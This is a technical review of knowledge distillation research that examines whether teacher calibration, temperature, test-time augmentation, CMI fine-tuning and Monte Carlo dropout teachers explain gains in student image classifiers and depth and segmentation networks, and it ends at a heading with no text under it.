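Kim and colleagues distilled each of 17 trained CIFAR-100 classifiers into two students, a WRN-16-2 and a ShuffleNetV2 (a small network from another family). They compared how well the teachers' accuracy and calibration error predicted the students' accuracy. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for.

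| Predictor | WRN-16-2 students | ShuffleNetV2 students |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's calibration error | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Teacher's accuracy | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Expected calibration error covers only the top class, but a student learns from the whole vector. Kim and colleagues therefore used adaptive calibration error (ACE), which covers all $K$ classes and puts the same number of predictions in each of $R$ bins:

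$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big|\mathrm{acc}(r,k) - \mathrm{conf}(r,k)\big|$$

The two predictors overlap because an overconfident network's calibration error is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy. Among equally confident teachers, the more accurate ones are therefore better calibrated. The 17 teachers also had different architectures, which may have suited the students to different degrees. The correlation is strong, but it doesn't establish that calibration made the difference.

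To explain why overconfidence would harm a student, Kim and colleagues split the teacher's output into a calibrated part and an error. On training images an overconfident teacher usually favours the recorded class, so they approximate the error by the label itself:

$$p = (1-k)\,p_{\text{cal}} + k\,y$$

where $k$ is the strength of the overconfidence. The student's blended target then becomes

$$(1-\lambda+\lambda k)\,y + \lambda(1-k)\,p_{\text{cal}}$$

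With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $k = 0.5$, the label gets a weight of 0.55 and the calibrated part 0.45, although the experimenter meant to give the label only 0.1. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 would still leave half the weight on the label.

A temperature doesn't exactly undo this mixture. For example, a temperature of 2 changes a teacher output of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. Removing enough of the label to reach the same top probability would give 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03. This keeps the 9 to 1 ratio between the wrong classes, whereas the temperature reduces it to 3 to 1. If the ratios contain useful information about which classes look alike, the two corrections could produce different students.

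### Dividing the teacher's logits by 1.5

Temperature scaling can also change a teacher's calibration without changing anything else about the network. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, Kim and colleagues divided the teacher's logits by 1.5 before applying the usual distillation temperature of 4 to both teacher and student, so the teacher's total temperature was 6 and the student's was 4.

The difference between the teacher's and student's temperatures matters more than the size of either. If both have the same temperature, a student that matches the teacher perfectly reproduces its original logits, including their overconfidence. With a teacher temperature of 6 and a student temperature of 4, the student instead learns logits two thirds as large, which match those of the recalibrated teacher. The usual distillation temperature makes small probabilities count for more during training, but it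 doesn't by itself give the student a better-calibrated function to imitate.

When the teacher and student came from the same family, the extra factor improved standard distillation in all six pairs, by 0.13 to 0.99 percentage points and about 0.5 on average. Each result is an average over three runs, with spreads of 0.1 to 0.4 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. When the families differed, the change ranged from −0.16 to +2.17 points. The two largest gains were for MobileNetV2 students, for which standard distillation was barely better than training on labels (65.07% and 64.78%, against 64.60%).

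On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 student improved from 70.66% to 71.60% and a MobileNetV1 student from 68.58% to 71.55%. The baseline here used a temperature of 1 throughout, and with it the MobileNetV1 student did slightly worse than with labels alone. The comparison therefore shows that softening an overconfident teacher helps, but not whether calibration improves on a tuned distillation temperature.

Other ways of calibrating the teacher had similar effects. Across nine CIFAR-100 teachers, temperature scaling raised the student's accuracy by 0.5 points on average. Vector scaling, which learns a separate factor for each class, raised it by 0.4. Mixup, which trains the teacher on blends of two images and their labels, raised it by almost 1 point, but it also made the teachers about 1.5 points more accurate, so, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the gain can't be credited to calibration alone.

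For a ResNet-32x4 teacher, dividing the logits by 1.5 reduced the expected calibration error from 9.3% to 2.9% but raised the ACE from 0.081 to 0.131. The ShuffleNetV1 student improved by about 1 point, even though a higher ACE had strongly predicted lower student accuracy across the 17 teachers. Kim and colleagues suggest that a slightly underconfident teacher balances the overconfident labels in the loss. The labels had a weight of only 0.1, so this may not be the whole explanation.

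### Is it calibration or temperature?

Large teachers sometimes produce worse students than medium-sized ones, a problem known as capacity mismatch. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit the Essence of Distilling Knowledge through Calibration*, attribute this to the poor calibration of large networks.

The first experiment used artificial data whose class probabilities could be calculated. A network trained on the true probabilities of ten overlapping classes averaged 89.82% accuracy over five runs, compared with 89.13% for the same network trained on labels. The bigger difference was in consistency, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.3 points for probabilities and 1.3 for labels. The best run with labels beat the best run with probabilities. These results fit the theory of gradient noise, but a teacher with the exact probabilities provides much more information than one that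 is only well calibrated, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of calibration alone.

For real images, they varied the temperature applied to both teacher and student, and trained the student only on the teacher's outputs. The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-56 teacher and a ResNet-14 student on CIFAR-100. All values except the temperature are percentages. DIST is the loss based on correlations between the student's and teacher's predictions.

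| Temperature | Teacher's calibration error | Student, standard loss | Student, DIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 68.09 | 67.35 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 68.28 | 68.19 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 68.56 | 68.77 |
| 2.5 | 21.3 | 68.57 | 68.63 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 67.98 | 68.92 |
| 4 | 45.0 | 67.46 | 68.41 |
| 6 | 57.0 | 67.20 | 68.93 |
| 8 | 61.7 | 66.80 | 66.97 |

Over all 11 temperatures, the rank correlation between the teacher's calibration error and the student's accuracy was −0.92 with the standard loss, and −0.76 and −0.99 for two other teachers of the same student. These correlations aren't strong evidence that better-calibrated teachers produce better students, because most of the temperatures are so high that the calibration error simply rises with them. The temperature itself has rank correlations of −0.89, −0.69 and −1.00 with the students' accuracy, so knowing the calibration error adds very little. All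 three teachers were also best calibrated at a temperature of 1.5, while their students did best at 2.5, 3 and 1.

Another reason to doubt that calibration caused the decline is that the loss that Fan and colleagues give omits the $T^2$ factor of Hinton and colleagues. Without it, a high temperature shrinks the gradients and slows the student's training. This could help explain why their students got worse above a temperature of about 3, while the students of Morad and colleagues' deterministic teachers did best at 4.

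Their remedy for badly calibrated teachers is a loss that depends less on the exact probabilities. With DIST, a ranking-based loss, the rank correlation was close to zero for two teachers and −0.50 for the third, and they conclude that ranking-based losses are insensitive to the teacher's calibration. The best DIST students were 0.4 to 1.1 points more accurate than the best students trained with the standard loss. However, a rank correlation of zero also results when accuracy first rises and then falls, as it does in the last column of the table. For this pair, accuracy varied by 1.96 points over the whole range of temperatures with DIST and by 1.82 with the standard loss. Temperatures of 3 to 6 reduced accuracy much less with DIST, but it was still sensitive to the teacher's probabilities.

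If variational teachers help because they are better calibrated, and DIST removes the effect of calibration, their benefit should be smaller under DIST. Morad and colleagues measured a benefit of 2.0 points with DIST and 1.9 with standard distillation. So either DIST is sensitive to calibration, or the benefit has another source.

Fan and colleagues also reinterpret two older remedies for capacity mismatch. One is to distil a large teacher into a medium-sized assistant, which then teaches the student. In most of their comparisons the larger assistants were also better calibrated, so the effects of size and calibration are hard to separate. In one comparison, however, two assistants had nearly the same calibration error (9.94% and 9.92%) even though one had four times as many weights, and their students were almost equally accurate (67.96% and 67.97%). This supports calibration rather than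 size as the explanation, but it is a single case.

The other remedy is to stop training the teacher early. With no temperature adjustment, a WRN-28-1 student reached 71.09% when its WRN-28-3 teacher had trained for 130 epochs and 69.67% when the teacher had trained for 200. At a temperature of 1.6, stopping early made almost no difference, as the student reached 71.59% with a teacher stopped at 140 epochs and 71.71% with the fully trained one. Adjusting the temperature could therefore replace early stopping, and it gave slightly better results.

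### Averaging over altered images

Morad and colleagues used test-time augmentation teachers that averaged ten predictions for each training image, one per cropped and rotated copy. Averaging softens a target only when the predictions disagree. If a teacher gave cat a probability of 0.9 on seven copies of a blurred photograph and 0.2 on the other three, the target for cat would be 0.69. If it gave 0.99 on all ten, the target would be 0.99.

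The students hardly benefited, gaining an average of about 0.1 points in accuracy over students of the plain deterministic teacher. The changes ranged from −0.37 to +0.53 points, and eight of the 12 pairs improved. Variational and Laplace teachers produced average gains of 1.9 and 0.9 points. Averaging ten predictions is therefore not enough to reproduce the effect of a Bayesian teacher, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the posterior, because the variational and Laplace targets may also have been softer.

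Several things could explain the small effect. A teacher trained on random crops has learned to give much the same answer for each, so the average would be close to any single prediction. If the teacher had never seen crops or rotations, its predictions would vary more across the copies, but partly because some copies had lost the relevant part of the object or looked unlike anything in the training data. This variation is a poor measure of how ambiguous the original photograph is. Averaging also does not remove errors that the teacher makes on every copy, such as confusing two breeds of dog.

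The reported accuracies are also for the best of the six settings. If augmentation mainly softens the targets, a temperature of 4 would already have softened them. Morad and colleagues give no separate results for augmented teachers at a temperature of 1, where softer targets should have helped most. They don't report the teacher's accuracy after averaging either, so it isn't clear that the averaged predictions were better than the original ones.

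Augmenting the student's training images can make it redundant to average the teacher's predictions over crops. Suppose the student sees a different crop in every epoch and the teacher predicts on that same crop. If the student gives the same output for every crop of an image, training on one crop at a time has the same effect on average as training on the teacher's mean over crops. In the same way, one draw of a variational teacher's weights per epoch replaces the average over many draws. Morad and colleagues don't mention augmenting the students' images, so this may not apply to their experiment, but it does apply to the many training recipes that use random crops.

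A student that responds differently to different crops can learn more than the teacher's average prediction. For example, it can learn how the prediction changes when a crop removes a fox's ears. *Knowledge Distillation: A Good Teacher Is Patient and Consistent* (Beyer et al., 2022) takes this approach, recommending that teacher and student receive exactly the same view of each image, with strong augmentation and very long training, instead of computing one target per image in advance.

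In the earlier *Data Distillation* (2018), Radosavovic and colleagues successfully used averaged predictions to label photographs that had no labels. They combined one network's predictions over flipped and rescaled copies of each photograph, and trained a new network on the results. The student gained extra training images, and the averaging made their labels more reliable. In the experiment of Morad and colleagues, every image already had a label.

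Better calibration from augmentation takes some care too. Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration*, learned how much weight to give each type of alteration from 1,000 held-out images. Their method also limits the influence of the altered copies so that they never change the predicted class, since earlier work had found that averaging can turn correct predictions into wrong ones. They tested a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and on a set of aerial photographs:

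| | CIFAR-100: negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-100: calibration error | Aerial: negative log-likelihood | Aerial: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.21 | 13.3% | 0.30 | 3.1% |
| One tuned temperature | 1.02 | 2.4% | 0.26 | 3.0% |
| Weighted augmentation | 0.96 | 1.9% | 0.14 | 2.2% |

A single temperature achieved three quarters of the improvement in negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 but only a quarter on the aerial photographs, where the altered copies provided an improvement that a temperature could not. The best alterations also depended on the dataset. With the simpler version of the method, shown in the table, the combinations that worked best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were the two worst on the aerial photographs.

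The learned weights multiply the logits, so they act partly as temperatures. Conde and colleagues don't compare them with a plain average in their main results, and Morad and colleagues trained their student networks on a plain average. On this evidence, a teacher with learned weights would be a better test of augmentation, though on CIFAR-100 the benefit over a tuned temperature would probably still be small.

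### Retraining the teacher for its probabilities

Morad and colleagues also tested two teachers trained with losses modified to estimate the Bayes class probabilities better. In *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information*, Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2024) note that two photographs of dogs share a label even if one dog is in a jungle and the other is in a desert. Ordinary training pushes the teacher towards the same output for both photographs, but Ye and colleagues want the outputs to keep some of the difference.

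They measure the difference by conditional mutual information (CMI), which is how much the teacher's output reveals about the image once the label is known:

$$\mathrm{CMI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_n)\,\Vert\,Q^{y_n}\big)$$

where $Q^y$ is the teacher's average output over the training images labelled $y$. If a teacher gives every dog 0.9 for dog, 0.05 for wolf and 0.05 for fox, the CMI of that class is zero. If it instead gives half the dogs 0.1 for wolf and the other half 0.1 for fox, the average output is the same but the CMI is 0.069 nats. The teacher's confidence in the recorded class hasn't changed, only the information about individual images.

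Ye and colleagues take a trained teacher, calculate the class averages once and hold them fixed, then fine-tune the network to increase the log-likelihood of the labels plus a multiple of the CMI. These teachers are less accurate, but Ye and colleagues report that their students are more accurate under several distillation methods, by up to 3.32 points. With 5% of the training images, the gain reached 5.72 points. They also propose that distillation temperature works by raising the CMI. For one pair of networks, both the CMI and the student's accuracy were highest at a temperature of 2.

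They infer from the students' accuracy that the new teachers estimate the class probabilities more accurately, but this doesn't follow. With unlimited data, the Bayes class probabilities maximise the log-likelihood, and adding a reward for CMI moves the optimum away from them. The extra term can help only because a teacher trained on limited data has memorised its labels and lost differences that the true probabilities contain. CMI doesn't favour real differences over exaggerated ones, so the students' gains could come from useful variation in the targets even if the probabilities are no closer to the truth.

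The gain disappeared in Morad and colleagues' experiments. Their students of CMI teachers scored between 0.42 points below and 0.49 points above those of deterministic teachers, with an average difference of 0.03. They used the official code and the recommended fine-tuning settings, but note that they trained their networks with different hyperparameters. Ye and colleagues also used other distillation settings and didn't choose the best of several combinations. Choosing the best combination helps a deterministic teacher more, because a good temperature can supply some of what fine-tuning adds.

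However, the detailed results suggest that the fine-tuning barely changed the teachers. At a temperature of 1, the students of CMI teachers were on average only 0.06 points better than those of deterministic teachers, whereas the students of Laplace teachers were 3.0 points better. The CMI teachers were also slightly more accurate than the original teachers, whereas Ye and colleagues' CMI teachers were less accurate than their originals.

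The gradient of the CMI offers a possible reason. For one image, with the class averages fixed, its gradient with respect to logit $z_i$ is

$$p_i\left(\log\frac{p_i}{Q_i} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,Q)\right)$$

If the teacher has memorised the training images, $p_i$ is almost zero for every wrong class, and so is the gradient. For the recorded class, $p_i$ and $Q_i$ are both close to 1, so the bracket is almost zero. Twenty epochs at a low learning rate may then not be enough to restore the differences that training removed. Fine-tuning would work better on a less overfitted teacher.

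The second teacher comes from *How to Train the Teacher Model for Effective Knowledge Distillation* (2024) by Hamidi and colleagues, who train it with mean squared error instead of cross-entropy. The true class probabilities minimise the expected value of both losses, but squared error penalises confident mistakes less severely. Morad and colleagues found that, in the six pairs with related architectures, students of these teachers were 0.9 to 3.5 points less accurate than students of deterministic teachers.

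Three of the four teacher networks were themselves less accurate with squared error, the ResNet-50 by 3.65 points. Optimisation may be the cause. The gradient of squared error on softmax probabilities shrinks when the recorded class has a very low probability. For a uniform guess over 100 classes, the gradient for the recorded class's logit is −0.02, compared with −0.99 for cross-entropy. The network therefore learns little from images it gets badly wrong. Adam can compensate for gradients that are small overall, but not for this imbalance between images.

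Morad and colleagues again point to different hyperparameters and distillation settings. They add that the squared-error teacher often beats the deterministic one when all temperatures are 1 and the student learns only from the teacher, though their figures show this in four of the 12 pairs. Three of those students were ResNet-18s, which gained 1.2 to 1.5 points, and the fourth gained only 0.03. The two WRN-40-1 students fell from about 65% to about 54%. Neither teacher's training settings were re-tuned for these networks, so the results show that the methods don't transfer easily but don't rule out that they can work.

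### Soft targets as label smoothing

Regularisation could instead explain all these gains. Label smoothing moves a little probability from the recorded class to all the others, by the same amount for every image, and often improves a classifier without any teacher. In *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2020) treat distillation as label smoothing that varies by image.

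They assume that each image has an unknown vector of class probabilities, with a Dirichlet distribution as the prior. The student learns the most probable vector given the prior and the one observed label. If the prior has strength $\beta$ and is centred on a vector $p$, the best target is

$$\frac{y + \beta p}{1 + \beta}$$

This is the familiar blend of label and teacher, with $\lambda = \beta/(1+\beta)$. When $p$ is uniform, it is label smoothing. With five classes and $\beta = 0.25$, the recorded class gets 0.84 and each of the others gets 0.04. Label smoothing is therefore distillation from a teacher that assigns equal probability to every class for every image, whereas a real teacher provides a different prior for each image.

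Zhang and Sabuncu distinguish a teacher's predictive uncertainty, which is the average entropy of its probability vectors, from its confidence diversity, which is how much the probability it gives the labelled class varies from image to image. Label smoothing increases predictive uncertainty but not confidence diversity, because it softens the labels of a typical cat and a barely recognisable one by the same amount.

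They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and distilled it into a new network with the same architecture, then repeated this for ten generations. Accuracy generally rose, along with the predictive uncertainty and confidence diversity of the teachers. In a second experiment, they raised the temperature of a single teacher but not the student's. With a suitable temperature, one generation of distillation produced a more accurate student than the best of the ten generations. Predictive uncertainty kept rising with the temperature, while confidence diversity levelled off at a temperature of about 2.5, close to where the students' accuracy stopped improving. They also devised a form of label smoothing that varies between images and doesn't need a separately trained teacher. It often outperformed ordinary label smoothing.

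This suggests that variation between images matters, not only the average softness. A Laplace teacher could add such variation through its separate temperature for each image. But one fixed temperature also increases confidence diversity. At a temperature of 1, an overfitted teacher predicts the class of nearly every training image with a probability close to 1. Dividing the logits by a higher temperature reveals differences between images that the logits already contained.

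If soft targets help because they estimate the Bayes class probabilities, as in the class-probability account, the best targets are the most accurate estimates. But if they help by regularising the student, as in the smoothing account, the best targets may be softer than the true probabilities, by an amount that depends on how badly the student would otherwise overfit. Several results seem to favour regularisation. Kim and colleagues found that slightly underconfident teachers did well, and in experiments by Fan and colleagues, two of the three teachers produced their best students when the teacher's calibration error was above 20%.

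These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers measured the teacher's calibration on test images, while the students learned from its predictions on training images. A teacher is more confident about images it was trained on, so a temperature that calibrates it on test images is too low for the training images. A higher temperature may bring the student's targets closer to the true probabilities even as it worsens calibration on test images. The cross-fitting of Dao and colleagues would remove this mismatch, because each target comes from a teacher that wasn't trained on that image.

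Shuffling the wrong-class probabilities within each target would be a cleaner test, because it would keep the confidence of every target but destroy the information about which classes look alike. If only the amount of smoothing mattered, the student would do just as well. A result from Ye and colleagues makes this unlikely. They removed all images of a class from the student's training data, so the student could learn about that class only from the probability the teacher gave it on other images. The student recognised none of the test images of one such class with an ordinary teacher, but up to 84% with a CMI teacher. Uniform smoothing could not achieve this, because it gives the missing class the same small probability on every image and so provides no information about what the class looks like.

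## Monte Carlo dropout teachers and single-pass students

A Monte Carlo dropout teacher may run 50 or 100 times per input, which is too slow for a car or a robot. A single-pass student often has the same architecture as its teacher, so it saves time only by running once. Three papers, from 2016, 2018 and 2020, developed the idea.

### Matching the average over dropout masks

Ordinary dropout networks already use a shortcut at prediction time: they keep every unit on and multiply the outputs by $1-p$, where $p$ is the dropout rate, because fewer units were on during training. This gives the right average for a linear layer, but not when a nonlinear function follows. Suppose one unit adds 4 to a two-class logit when it is on, and dropout removes it half the time. The logit is either 4 or 0, and the average of the two probabilities (0.982 and 0.5) is 0.741. Halving the unit's output gives a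 logit of 2 and a probability of 0.881, so the shortcut's prediction is overconfident here.

Rota Bulò, Porzi and Kontschieder (2016), in *Dropout Distillation*, trained a student to match the true average instead. At each step they drew one random dropout mask per image and used the teacher's single noisy output as the target. They proved that this leads to the same best student as the full average if the loss has the form

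$$\ell(p, q) = g_1(p) + g_2(q) + p^{\top} g_3(q)$$

where $p$ is the teacher's output and $q$ the student's. The last term is linear in $p$, so the noise averages out, as it does with cross-entropy. Squared error and the Kullback-Leibler divergence both have this form. For other losses that are convex in the teacher's output, the procedure minimises an upper bound on the intended loss.

Their students started from the teacher's weights and trained for 30 more epochs without labels, on training images with a random 20% of the pixels set to zero. The table shows test errors in per cent.

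| Dataset and network | Scaling shortcut | 100 dropout passes | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Quick | 18.15 | 16.78 | 17.20 |
| CIFAR-10, AllConv | 11.20 | 10.60 | 10.80 |
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 11.16 | 11.04 | 11.14 |
| CIFAR-100, AllConv | 32.46 | 30.99 | 32.07 |
| CIFAR-100, NiN | 35.28 | 35.05 | 35.20 |

The students recovered 17% to 69% of the improvement that sampling gives over the shortcut. A reviewer for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper, called the gains "very modest".

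Smaller students had mixed results. Shrinking one layer of the Quick network removed about 40% of its parameters, and the student's error of 18.02% was still slightly below that of the full network with the shortcut. When Rota Bulò and colleagues shrank every layer, distillation beat training on labels, but only at moderate compression. They think soft targets act as a regulariser, which a very small network doesn't need because it can hardly overfit.

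### A student trained for its confidence

Rota Bulò and colleagues measured only accuracy. Gurau, Bewley and Posner (2018), in *Dropout Distillation for Efficiently Estimating Model Confidence*, wanted better confidence scores for robots. They ran a DenseNet image classifier 100 times on each CIFAR-10 training image and averaged the logits. They then trained a new network with the same architecture on both the labels and the averaged logits, using squared error as the loss for matching the logits.

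Averaging logits is different from averaging probabilities. In the example above the average logit is 2, which gives 0.881, the same overconfident answer as the shortcut. Most of the softening that comes from disagreement between passes is therefore missing from these targets. The student was nevertheless much better calibrated than the plain network:

| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 100 dropout passes | Student |
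|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 13.3 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Mean squared calibration error | 0.968 | 0.033 | 0.093 |

The plain network gave 77% of its predictions a confidence above 0.95, while the student did so for only 38%. The student was slightly underconfident, and its average entropy (0.44) was well above that of the sampled teacher (0.28), so imitating the teacher can't explain all of its uncertainty. Perhaps it failed to reproduce the teacher's largest logits, which would soften its predictions whether or not the targets came from dropout.

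Gurau and colleagues also report that the plain network had the best negative log-likelihood, and conclude that this score is a poor guide to calibration. But their formula uses the probability of the predicted class instead of the labelled class, so a network scores better for being confident even when it is wrong. The standard formula might have ranked the networks differently.

They repeated the experiment with object detectors on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Fine-tuning with ten dropout passes per target more than halved the calibration error of two detectors, while average precision stayed at 0.292 for one and fell from 0.320 to 0.318 for the other. When the sampled teacher missed an object entirely, the student's target was a uniform distribution over the classes, which may account for some of the improvement. Neither experiment includes a comparison with a student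 distilled from the plain network or with a tuned temperature, so neither shows that the dropout samples caused the improvement.

### A student that outputs a distribution

In *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained the student to output a mean and a variance, and treated the teacher's samples as data drawn from that distribution. They did this to preserve the disagreement among the samples, which averaging discards.

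One of their tasks is to estimate the distance to the surface at each pixel of a photograph. The teacher runs five times on each image, with a new dropout mask for each pass, and so gives five depths $\hat y_{ti}$ for pixel $i$. The student has no dropout and runs once, giving a mean $\mu_i$ and a log-variance $s_i = \ln \sigma_i^2$. Any value of $s_i$ corresponds to a positive variance, so training needs no constraint. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the samples under a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian:

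$$\mathcal{L}_s = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\Big(\sqrt{2}\,e^{-s_i/2}\,\lvert \hat y_{ti} - \mu_i\rvert + \tfrac{1}{2}s_i\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels and $M = 5$ is the number of samples. Since $e^{-s/2} = 1/\sigma$, the first term is the distance from the sample to the mean, measured relative to $\sigma$. The second term is $\ln\sigma$, which keeps the student from lowering the loss by predicting a very large $\sigma$.

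Suppose the teacher's five depths for a pixel are 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 metres. The best mean is the median, 3.0, and the average distance from it is 0.16. The loss then depends only on $\sigma$:

| $\sigma$ (metres) | Distance term | $\ln\sigma$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.26 | −2.30 | −0.04 |
| 0.226 | 1.00 | −1.49 | −0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.69 | −0.24 |

The minimum is at $\sigma = \sqrt{2} \times 0.16 = 0.226$, close to the samples' standard deviation of 0.21. Five samples give a poor estimate of spread, but the student gets five new ones in every epoch, or 150 over the 30 epochs of training on indoor scenes. An ensemble of five networks gives the same five predictions every epoch. When Shen and colleagues used such an ensemble as the teacher, the student's uncertainty estimates were worse than with a dropout teacher, which they attribute to the small number of samples.

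Some of the teachers also estimate the noise in each pixel. For these teachers, each of the five samples gets ten random draws of noise, and the student fits all 50 values. The student still has only one variance per output, so it learns the total uncertainty and cannot separate noise in the data from uncertainty about the model.

The other task is segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. The student outputs a Gaussian for each logit, with the loss

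$$\mathcal{L}_s = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,t}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s_i}\lVert \hat y_{ti} - \mu_i\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s_i\Big)$$

where $\hat y_{ti}$ now stands for the teacher's logits. No formula gives the average of a softmax over Gaussian logits, so at prediction time the software draws 50 sets of logits from the student's output and applies the softmax to each. Their mean is the prediction, and their disagreement gives the mutual information. Only the softmax runs 50 times, which takes very little computation. (A Dirichlet distribution would need no sampling at all, but Shen and colleagues found it numerically unstable.)

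Because the Gaussians are independent, the student's draws can disagree about class probabilities even when the teacher's passes agree. For example, teacher passes with logits of (4, 2) and (6, 4) both give the first class a probability of 0.881. The student learns only that each logit varies by about 1 around its mean, so its draws will include pairs such as (4, 4) and (6, 2), which give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.982.

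Training on the teacher's samples alone sometimes made the student's predictions worse, so Shen and colleagues added the teacher's original training loss on the true labels, with a weight of 1. For depth, this loss is the absolute error, whose gradient with respect to the mean always has size 1. The gradient from the teacher's samples is at most $\sqrt{2}/\sigma$, or 6.25 in the example above, and would be at most 0.625 if the samples were spread ten times as widely. The labels therefore have the most influence on pixels where the teacher's samples vary most.

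### Accuracy, uncertainty and speed

Shen and colleagues used two segmentation datasets, CamVid (street scenes) and Pascal VOC (everyday photographs), and two depth datasets, NYU (indoor scenes) and KITTI (driving). The teachers ran 50 times per image. The table shows the teacher's result followed by the student's, for teachers that don't estimate pixel noise. Segmentation quality is the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. Depth quality is the root mean squared error in metres, where lower is better.

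| Dataset | Prediction quality | Calibration error | Ranking error | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid | 0.645 → 0.650 | 0.0038 → 0.0022 | 0.0147 → 0.0160 | 1.6 → 0.078 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.697 → 0.727 | 0.063 → 0.059 | 0.0435 → 0.0382 | 0.51 → 0.028 |
| NYU | 0.542 → 0.540 | 0.094 → 0.081 | 0.0601 → 0.0606 | 0.73 → 0.016 |
| KITTI | 4.80 → 4.75 | 0.078 → 0.030 | 0.0070 → 0.0066 | 0.28 → 0.007 |

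The ranking error (the area under the sparsification error curve) measures whether the uncertain pixels are the ones the network gets wrong. To compute it, one removes pixels, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average error of those that remain. The score is the area between this curve and the best possible one, obtained by removing the pixels with the largest errors first, so a perfect ranking scores zero.

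The student was better calibrated than the teacher on all four datasets, and again in the four comparisons where the teacher also estimated noise. The ranking was less consistent, with the student slightly worse in three of the eight comparisons. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, so differences as small as those on NYU could be due to chance. The student's uncertainty was about as good as the teacher's at a small fraction of the computation, but the results are too weak to call it better.

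The student was 46 times faster than the teacher on NYU and about 20 times faster on the segmentation data. The speedups differ because the teacher only has to repeat the computation that follows its first dropout layer; everything before that gives the same result on every pass and can be computed once. The depth network has dropout after almost every layer, so it repeats nearly all of its computation, while the segmentation network has dropout only in the middle and repeats less.

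Shen and colleagues also trained segmentation students on the average alone, following Rota Bulò and colleagues. These students did worse than the teacher on every measure, with a ranking error of 0.0259 on CamVid. It isn't clear whether they were also trained with labels and the extra augmentation described next, so the comparison may not isolate the value of learning the spread.

### Distilling on the teacher's own training images

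A teacher is more confident on its own training images, so its dropout passes agree more closely there than on new images. Suppose the passes vary by 0.1 metres on training images and by 0.3 on new ones. A student trained on the same images will learn to output a spread of about 0.1, and nothing in its training teaches it to output 0.3 on new images. Even if it copies its targets perfectly, it may understate the teacher's uncertainty on the images people will use it for.

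Rota Bulò and colleagues described this problem in 2016 and recommended distilling on images the teacher has never seen, which need no labels. One ICML reviewer doubted this and asked why a compressed model shouldn't match the original on its training set. The paper's experiments gave the reviewer some support, since the errors for each network differed by at most about 0.3 points whether the students learned from the original training images, perturbed ones or the test images without labels. But the error rate depends only on the top class, which can stay the same while the uncertainty is badly wrong.

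Shen and colleagues measured the uncertainty itself. While training the student, they randomly changed the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation of each image by up to 20%, so that the teacher had to predict on versions it hadn't seen. As a control, they trained a teacher with the same changes. These results are for teachers that also estimate noise:

| | CamVid: calibration error | CamVid: ranking error | NYU: calibration error | NYU: ranking error |
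|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.0037 | 0.0162 | 0.058 | 0.0588 |
| Teacher with colour changes | 0.0039 | 0.0162 | 0.057 | 0.0590 |
| Student | 0.0046 | 0.0219 | 0.054 | 0.0591 |
| Student with colour changes | 0.0029 | 0.0160 | 0.051 | 0.0580 |

On CamVid, the student trained without colour augmentation was clearly worse than its teacher, but with augmentation it no longer was. Augmentation did not help the teacher, which suggests that the student benefited from more realistic targets rather than from augmentation itself. On NYU, the effect was small.

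The explanation is plausible, but the control doesn't settle it. The CamVid student started from the teacher's weights and trained for another 80,000 steps, so it had more opportunity to overfit and perhaps more need of augmentation. Comparing the teacher's mutual information on training images, recoloured training images and new images would test the explanation directly. Recoloured photographs also still show the same streets, so Dao and colleagues' cross-fitting or unlabelled images would deal with the problem more thoroughly. Gurau and colleagues used the same images for teacher and student, and left additional data for later work.

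### Why a student can beat the teacher it copies

A student that copied the sampled teacher perfectly would be exactly as good as the teacher, so a student that does better must have learned something else, and the labels are the obvious source. Rota Bulò et al. trained their students without labels, and in their main comparison no student had a lower error than 100 dropout passes. Gurau et al. and Shen et al. trained their students on labels as well as the teacher's outputs, and these students often did better than the teacher.

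Extra training may have helped too, since three of the four kinds of student in Shen and colleagues' experiments continued training from the teacher's weights. It can't be the only cause, because the KITTI student was trained from scratch and still did slightly better. Shen and colleagues mainly credit the loss, which reduces the influence of samples where the spread is large.

The label term could also improve the uncertainty estimates. Suppose the pixel with a median sampled depth of 3.0 metres has a true depth of 3.5, and the student has learned to predict 3.5. The teacher's samples are then 0.46 metres from the student's mean on average, so the best $\sigma$ rises from 0.226 to 0.65, although the spread of the teacher's samples hasn't changed. The student's spread therefore includes the difference between its prediction and the teacher's. This is useful where the teacher is confidently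 wrong, but it isn't the teacher's epistemic uncertainty. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels make the two distributions differ, and believe that the differences are beneficial.

A fair control would be to continue training the teacher's network without dropout, on the labels and recoloured images, for as many steps as the student was trained. If that network matched the student's accuracy, the teacher's samples would be contributing only the uncertainty estimate.

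### Is the spread worth copying?

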